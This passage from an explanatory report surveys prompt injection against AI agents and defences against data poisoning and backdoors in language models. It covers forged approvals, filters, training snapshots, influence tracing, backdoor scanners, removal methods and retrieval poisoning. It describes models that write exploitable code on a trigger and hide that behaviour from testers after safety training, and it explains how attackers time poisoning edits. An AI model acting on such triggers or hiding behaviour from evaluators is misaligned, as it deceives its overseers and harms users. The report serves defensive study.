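They prove a limited version of this. Imagine two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the department head has approved the refund, and in the other an attacker has forged the approval. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability p in both. The two chances of error are then

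p (paying the attacker) and 1 − p (refusing the real request)

They add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Better reasoning can't help, because nothing the agent knows distinguishes the two situations.

The proof is sound, but it depends on such a pair of situations existing, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it may not exist in every system. A reliable check removes the pair. For example, if the agent can look up the approval in the company's own records, it can tell a forged email from a real one. A social platform has an advantage because it can identify the account that wrote each message, and it could pass that information to the agent in a form that a post can't imitate. That would stop a stranger's text from passing as the user's own words, but it would not show whether the account's owner was telling the truth or whether someone had stolen the account.

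The argument also isn't specific to language models, since a human clerk with the same email and no way to check it would face the same choice. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is pessimistic because language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, which is a different problem. A better kind of model might remove that weakness, but it would still need a way to verify claims.

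Nor does the proof establish how often an agent will be wrong, or how much the errors will cost. Suppose a share q of the requests that look alike are attacks. Carrying out an attack costs h, and refusing a genuine request costs b. Acting is then better on average only if

(1 − q) × b > q × h

If one in a thousand requests of a given kind is an attack, the agent should carry out such requests as long as acting on an attack does less than 999 times the harm of refusing a legitimate request. Calendar reminders may meet that condition, but transfers that empty a wallet do not.

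System design can change these quantities without requiring the agent to judge each message correctly. A spending limit lowers h. A confirmation step gives the agent new information, which may let it tell the two situations apart. A rule against sending money on a stranger's word will sometimes make the agent refuse a genuine request, but it is worthwhile if such requests are rare or the user can easily approve them another way.

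Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolating an agent from outside text would also make it ignore genuine approvals. This is a serious drawback for an agent that handles office email, because much of that work is acting on what other people write. It matters less for an assistant that answers questions about public posts, because the author of a post rarely needs authority over the assistant's tools. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend combining a model that reasons about context with a surrounding system that verifies claims.

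David C reached a similar conclusion in December 2025, writing that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. David C advises concentrating on safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and distrusting products that promise to stop injection and filters that only block known phrases. David C also recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent on X that had read a stranger's post could still search public posts but could not open the user's private messages.

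Operators should also record what their models read and which tools the models call, because an attacker will probably need several attempts, and failed tool calls can give an early warning. David C suggests that a language model may not be a good fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

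## Defences against poisoned data

Limits on what an agent may do can also contain the damage if the model itself has a backdoor. Hu and colleagues found that a command planted in their agents survived clean post-training. They consider monitoring the agent's actions the more practical defence because nobody can guarantee clean data. But checking tool calls doesn't stop a model from giving a false ferry time or favouring one brand. Preventing that requires stopping the poisoned text before it reaches the model, or finding and correcting what the model learned from it.

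### Accounts, records and snapshots

The platform can act first, by limiting how fast new accounts post, removing fake votes and suspending groups of accounts that publish the same text. These measures catch bulk campaigns, like the one that put about 5,000 posts on Moltbook in a minute. They work less well against a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents, because many ordinary users write that much. They also protect only the platform's own posts, while most of the comment sections that Graf and colleagues studied as a route into training data were on blogs and other websites.

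Limits on accounts protect feedback too. In the earlier example, ninety hostile ratings about ferries outnumbered ten honest ones. If three accounts had cast all ninety and the developer counted one rating per account, the hostile share would fall from 90% to 23% (3 of 13). The limit would not help if ninety people had cast one each. Community Notes works better in that case because it rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. A developer can also have vetted raters judge a sample of the same answers and look for subjects on which the public's votes differ from theirs. This check would probably miss an obscure subject, since the sample would include few answers about it.

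Developers can record where each document came from, when they collected it and which models they trained on it. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. These records help most after something has gone wrong. A developer who knows each document's address can remove a whole group of sites, as the makers of TildeOpen LLM did with the Pravda network. But an address doesn't establish who wrote the text or whether it is true. A stranger's comment on a reputable travel blog carries the blog's address, so it may benefit from the blog's reputation.

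Copying publicly editable sites at unpredictable times would make it much harder to poison the training data taken from them. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Suppose editors undo a false edit after ten minutes. If the site is copied at a random moment in a 30-day month, the chance that the copy includes the edit is 10 in 43,200, or about 0.02%. An attacker who knows the schedule can time the edit so that the copy is nearly certain to include it.

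The developer could instead copy only text that is at least a week old, which would exclude any edit that editors undo within that time. Neither method stops a false edit that no editor notices, and the delay also excludes genuine recent news.

### Filtering the documents

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on fine-tuning data. One flags examples containing words that are unusually frequent compared with a reference set. Another uses a language model to find suspicious themes in a sample and then remove the examples that match them.

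Both filters caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, where the trigger was a conspicuous word. They failed on covert poison, which looked like ordinary short answers but changed the trained model's opinion of a person, country or religion. In other tests, the researchers gave the language model a description of the attack and let the word filter compare the poisoned data with a clean version.

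| Filter | Standard backdoor caught | Covert poison caught | Covert poison caught with inside knowledge | False alarms on clean data, without inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 100% | 4.1% to 5.1% | 4.3% to 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Language model | 100% | 0.1% to 1.2% | 1.4% to 5.8% | 7.8% |

The filters flagged covertly poisoned examples about as often as clean ones, or less often, so they did little better than deleting examples at random. Having another model rewrite every answer weakened the planted opinion in seven of eight tests on two OpenAI models but usually left it clearly visible.

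These tests were hard for the defender because every example in the covert datasets was poisoned. The effect also depended on the poisoned share of the data, so an outsider who can add only a few posts to a large collection would probably achieve much less. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with a smaller share, 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones. Three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged quality also did badly there. In most settings they caught none of the poisoned examples, which read like normal material on their subject.

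False alarms do less harm when filtering training data than when filtering an assistant's input, because the developer only loses some text. Suppose a filter with a 5% false alarm rate screens 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. Even if it catches all 250, it also removes about 500,000 clean documents. The developer may accept that loss, but would struggle to discover the attack by reading the rejected documents, since only about one in 2,000 would be poisoned.

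An imperfect filter still makes an attack harder. If it catches a share c of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through must place

250 / (1 − c)

To get 250 poisoned documents past a filter, an attacker has to post 2,500 if the filter catches 90% of them, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. The extra posting also gives platforms more chances to notice the attack.

Deduplication catches copies of a single document, which are the easiest way to produce poisoned data in bulk. It misses reworded versions, and it also missed the comments Graf and colleagues planted, because the pages around them differed. Rewriting the data removed most of the triggers and gibberish in those comments but kept ordinary claims.

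### Checks during training and tracing afterwards

The overall training error is unlikely to reveal a few hundred bad documents among billions of tokens. A developer can save copies of the model at intervals and compare their answers on sensitive subjects. If a later copy shows a bias that an earlier one doesn't, the cause is probably in the data used between them, and the developer can restart training from the earlier copy. Like standard tests, this comparison would almost certainly miss a backdoor.

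Developers can also test their own process by planting known poison in the training data. The pretraining data for the open model *Apertus* (2025) includes two copies each of 50 synthetic conversations, which the developers planted and published. Researchers can check whether the planted behaviour survives realistic post-training. The result would apply mainly to similar poison, but researchers would not have to guess what was in the data.

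If a finished model makes a false claim F, the developer will want to know which documents taught it. For a document z in a training set D, the influence can be written as

log p(F | model trained on D) − log p(F | model trained on D without z)

Retraining the model separately for every document would take far too much computation, so methods called influence functions estimate how removing each document would change the model. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether the documents these methods rank highest actually have the property being investigated. The documents were relevant on average, but some were only loosely connected to the property. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting examples.

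Real training sets don't record which documents caused each behaviour, so *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) compared tracing methods using known bad examples, including backdoors and false facts, in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If 250 documents teach the same behaviour, removing any one may change almost nothing, so even a perfect method would have difficulty with them. Tracing is therefore more useful for finding a suspicious cluster, such as twenty similar comments from the same week, than for proving that one comment caused the behaviour. It also can't begin until someone has noticed the behaviour.

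### What further training removes

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that post-training may not be enough to remove a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and exploitable code when it stated the next. They then applied standard safety training, including training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers.

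Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining. Their result shows that passing ordinary safety training doesn't prove a model is clean, but it doesn't establish how often poison from the web would survive that training.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication on the Alignment Forum, found that whether a backdoor survived depended on details such as which model had it. Some effects were the opposite of those in the original study. For example, training a model to answer without first writing out its reasoning seemed to weaken the backdoor.

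The language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues weakened with clean pretraining also faded unpredictably. They had mixed the poison into the data in three ways, and each version worked almost perfectly at first. The versions then faded at different rates, and one that initially faded faster than another had the higher success rate of the two after 3,000 steps. A backdoor's success rate immediately after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

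### Searching a finished model for backdoors

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner for detecting backdoors that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner relies on memorisation, the ability of models to reproduce parts of their training text. The backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones.

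The scanner first has the model generate text under 510 different settings, starting from only the markers that normally come before a user's message. It then looks for fragments that recur in the output. To score a fragment x, it adds x to ordinary prompts and calculates an average of

γ × attention + δ × unpredictability + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer

where the Greek letters are fixed weights. Attention measures how strongly the rest of the prompt draws on the fragment. All three quantities tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt and then gives a predictable answer that differs from its usual one. In the last step the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring fragments on test prompts. It reports a backdoor if any of them changes the output enough.

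The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code, a harder task because the output varies. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

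The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore such near matches.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also acknowledges that the scanner can't examine a model available only through an online service. A company could scan its own assistant, but outside researchers could not unless it released the weights. The backdoors used to test the scanner were added by fine-tuning. A model might memorise a few hundred poisoned documents less strongly when they are part of a much larger pretraining set, which would make them harder to extract.

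Triggers based on a topic instead of a fixed phrase are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with such a backdoor, and only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. This tested only random generation, not Microsoft's whole procedure. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful behaviour and tried to identify topic-based triggers from the model's internal workings. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training the poisoned model to state its own trigger.

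*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) compared methods of finding backdoor triggers, using about 800 backdoored models. It assumed that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for. The most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate tokens and ranked them by how often they produced that behaviour. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

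The researchers had put the trigger in the list, though, so the test required a defender only to recognise it, not to think of trying it. Three methods that built candidate prompts from scratch never recovered the trigger and found general jailbreaks instead.

Jailbreaks also caused false alarms in the ranking. In one model, random tokens typically produced harmful answers in 53% of attempts, so a high score was weak evidence of a backdoor. Measuring how far each candidate bypassed the model's normal refusal mechanism removed most of these false alarms and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoors shifted scores on a test of truthfulness by up to 10%. A developer with a clean version of the model could use such a shift as a warning, but Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't have one.

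Other methods monitor or question the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detected from internal activity when backdoored test models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Such classifiers could raise an alarm when someone uses the trigger, even if earlier scans missed it. But the result comes from controlled models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor.

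Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly about preferences. A second model flagged a problem in every test of a model whose planted opinion was always active, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the opinion appeared only with a trigger.

### Removing a backdoor

Removing a backdoor means changing a model p into a model p′ so that, for any prompt x,

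p′(y | x with trigger) ≈ p(y | x) and p′(y | x) ≈ p(y | x)

After a backdoor is removed, the model should ignore the trigger and otherwise behave as before. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) attempts this by editing the weights directly, but assumes the defender already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that switching off selected internal features suppressed a language-switching backdoor whose trigger was also known. Either method could be used after a scan has found the trigger.

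A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can try to exploit similarities between backdoors. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) adds a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, which may also disable the unknown one. The method depends on both backdoors producing similar changes inside the model, which the paper found among backdoors for the same task. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies the same idea with eight backdoors, removing one at a time and measuring the effect on the others.

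*Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of searching for bad prompts. This method improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, so other kinds of training may work even though standard safety training failed in 2024.

A cruder method is pruning, which deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor is concentrated in a few of them. Hughes and colleagues removed either half of the attention heads or half of the MLP layers. For backdoors that switched off refusals, the average attack success rate fell from about 21% to 10% or 7%. But the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test.

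Pruning was even less effective against backdoors that made answers negative. Removing half of the components cut the backdoors' success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of ability. Removing 90% raised the success rate to between 61% and 81% and lowered the knowledge score to the level of guessing. A developer who cannot remove a backdoor cleanly may have to retrain from a copy of the model saved before the poison took effect.

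### Correcting what an assistant retrieves

A false page in search results is easier to correct than an error the model learned in training. The software assembles the fetched material again for each question, so once the operator blocks the page, the next answer can exclude it. A learned error is spread over many of the model's weights, so the operator can't delete it as a single entry. The operator can hide it temporarily with an instruction or an output filter, but removing it usually takes further training and new tests. Retrieval errors can also persist if other sites have copied the page or an agent has saved the claim in its memory.

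Operators can also reduce the influence of false pages before anyone reports them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes systems that give credible sources more weight and others that check whether most of the retrieved passages agree. Weighting by credibility would favour the ferry company's timetable over a stranger's post, but it can also favour a false comment on a reputable site.

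Taking the majority answer across sources helps only if the sources are independent. Suppose an assistant reads five pages and each has a 20% chance of being wrong in the same way. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three pages agree on the false claim is about 6%. If all five pages copied the same original, the chance is still 20%. In a data void, where only one page is available, the assistant has nothing to compare it with, so it should say that it found just one source or decline to answer. According to the survey, fluent planted text that fits its surroundings increasingly undermines these defences.

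*RAGuard* (2026) filters retrieved pages by removing documents that change the model's answer too much, but this can also remove legitimate opinions or unusual material, especially when the facts are in dispute. In its tests, attacks on an ordinary keyword search with no added defence never succeeded when up to 20% of the documents were poisoned, and succeeded about 1% of the time at 30%. However, the researchers designed their poison for systems that search by meaning, so the result doesn't show that keyword search would resist poison written to target it.

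Showing sources lets a careful user notice that an answer rests on one anonymous post. Showing them doesn't prevent the error, and the linked page may not support the claim beside it. Links also help moderators and fact-checkers report the right page, which the platform can then delete. Publishing a reliable page can also work where nobody has the authority to delete the false one, as Full Fact's corrections suggest.

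### What EU law requires

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act lists data poisoning among the threats that high-risk AI systems must address. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attempts to manipulate training data. Providers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. A draft European standard, *prEN 18282*, is meant to specify suitable cybersecurity measures.

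Under the 2026 amendment, these duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A general assistant such as Grok or Meta AI probably falls outside both groups. Annex III lists specific uses such as selecting job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and answering questions on a social network is not one of them. A recruitment tool that ranked candidates from their LinkedIn profiles would probably be covered, even if it ran on the same model as an exempt assistant.
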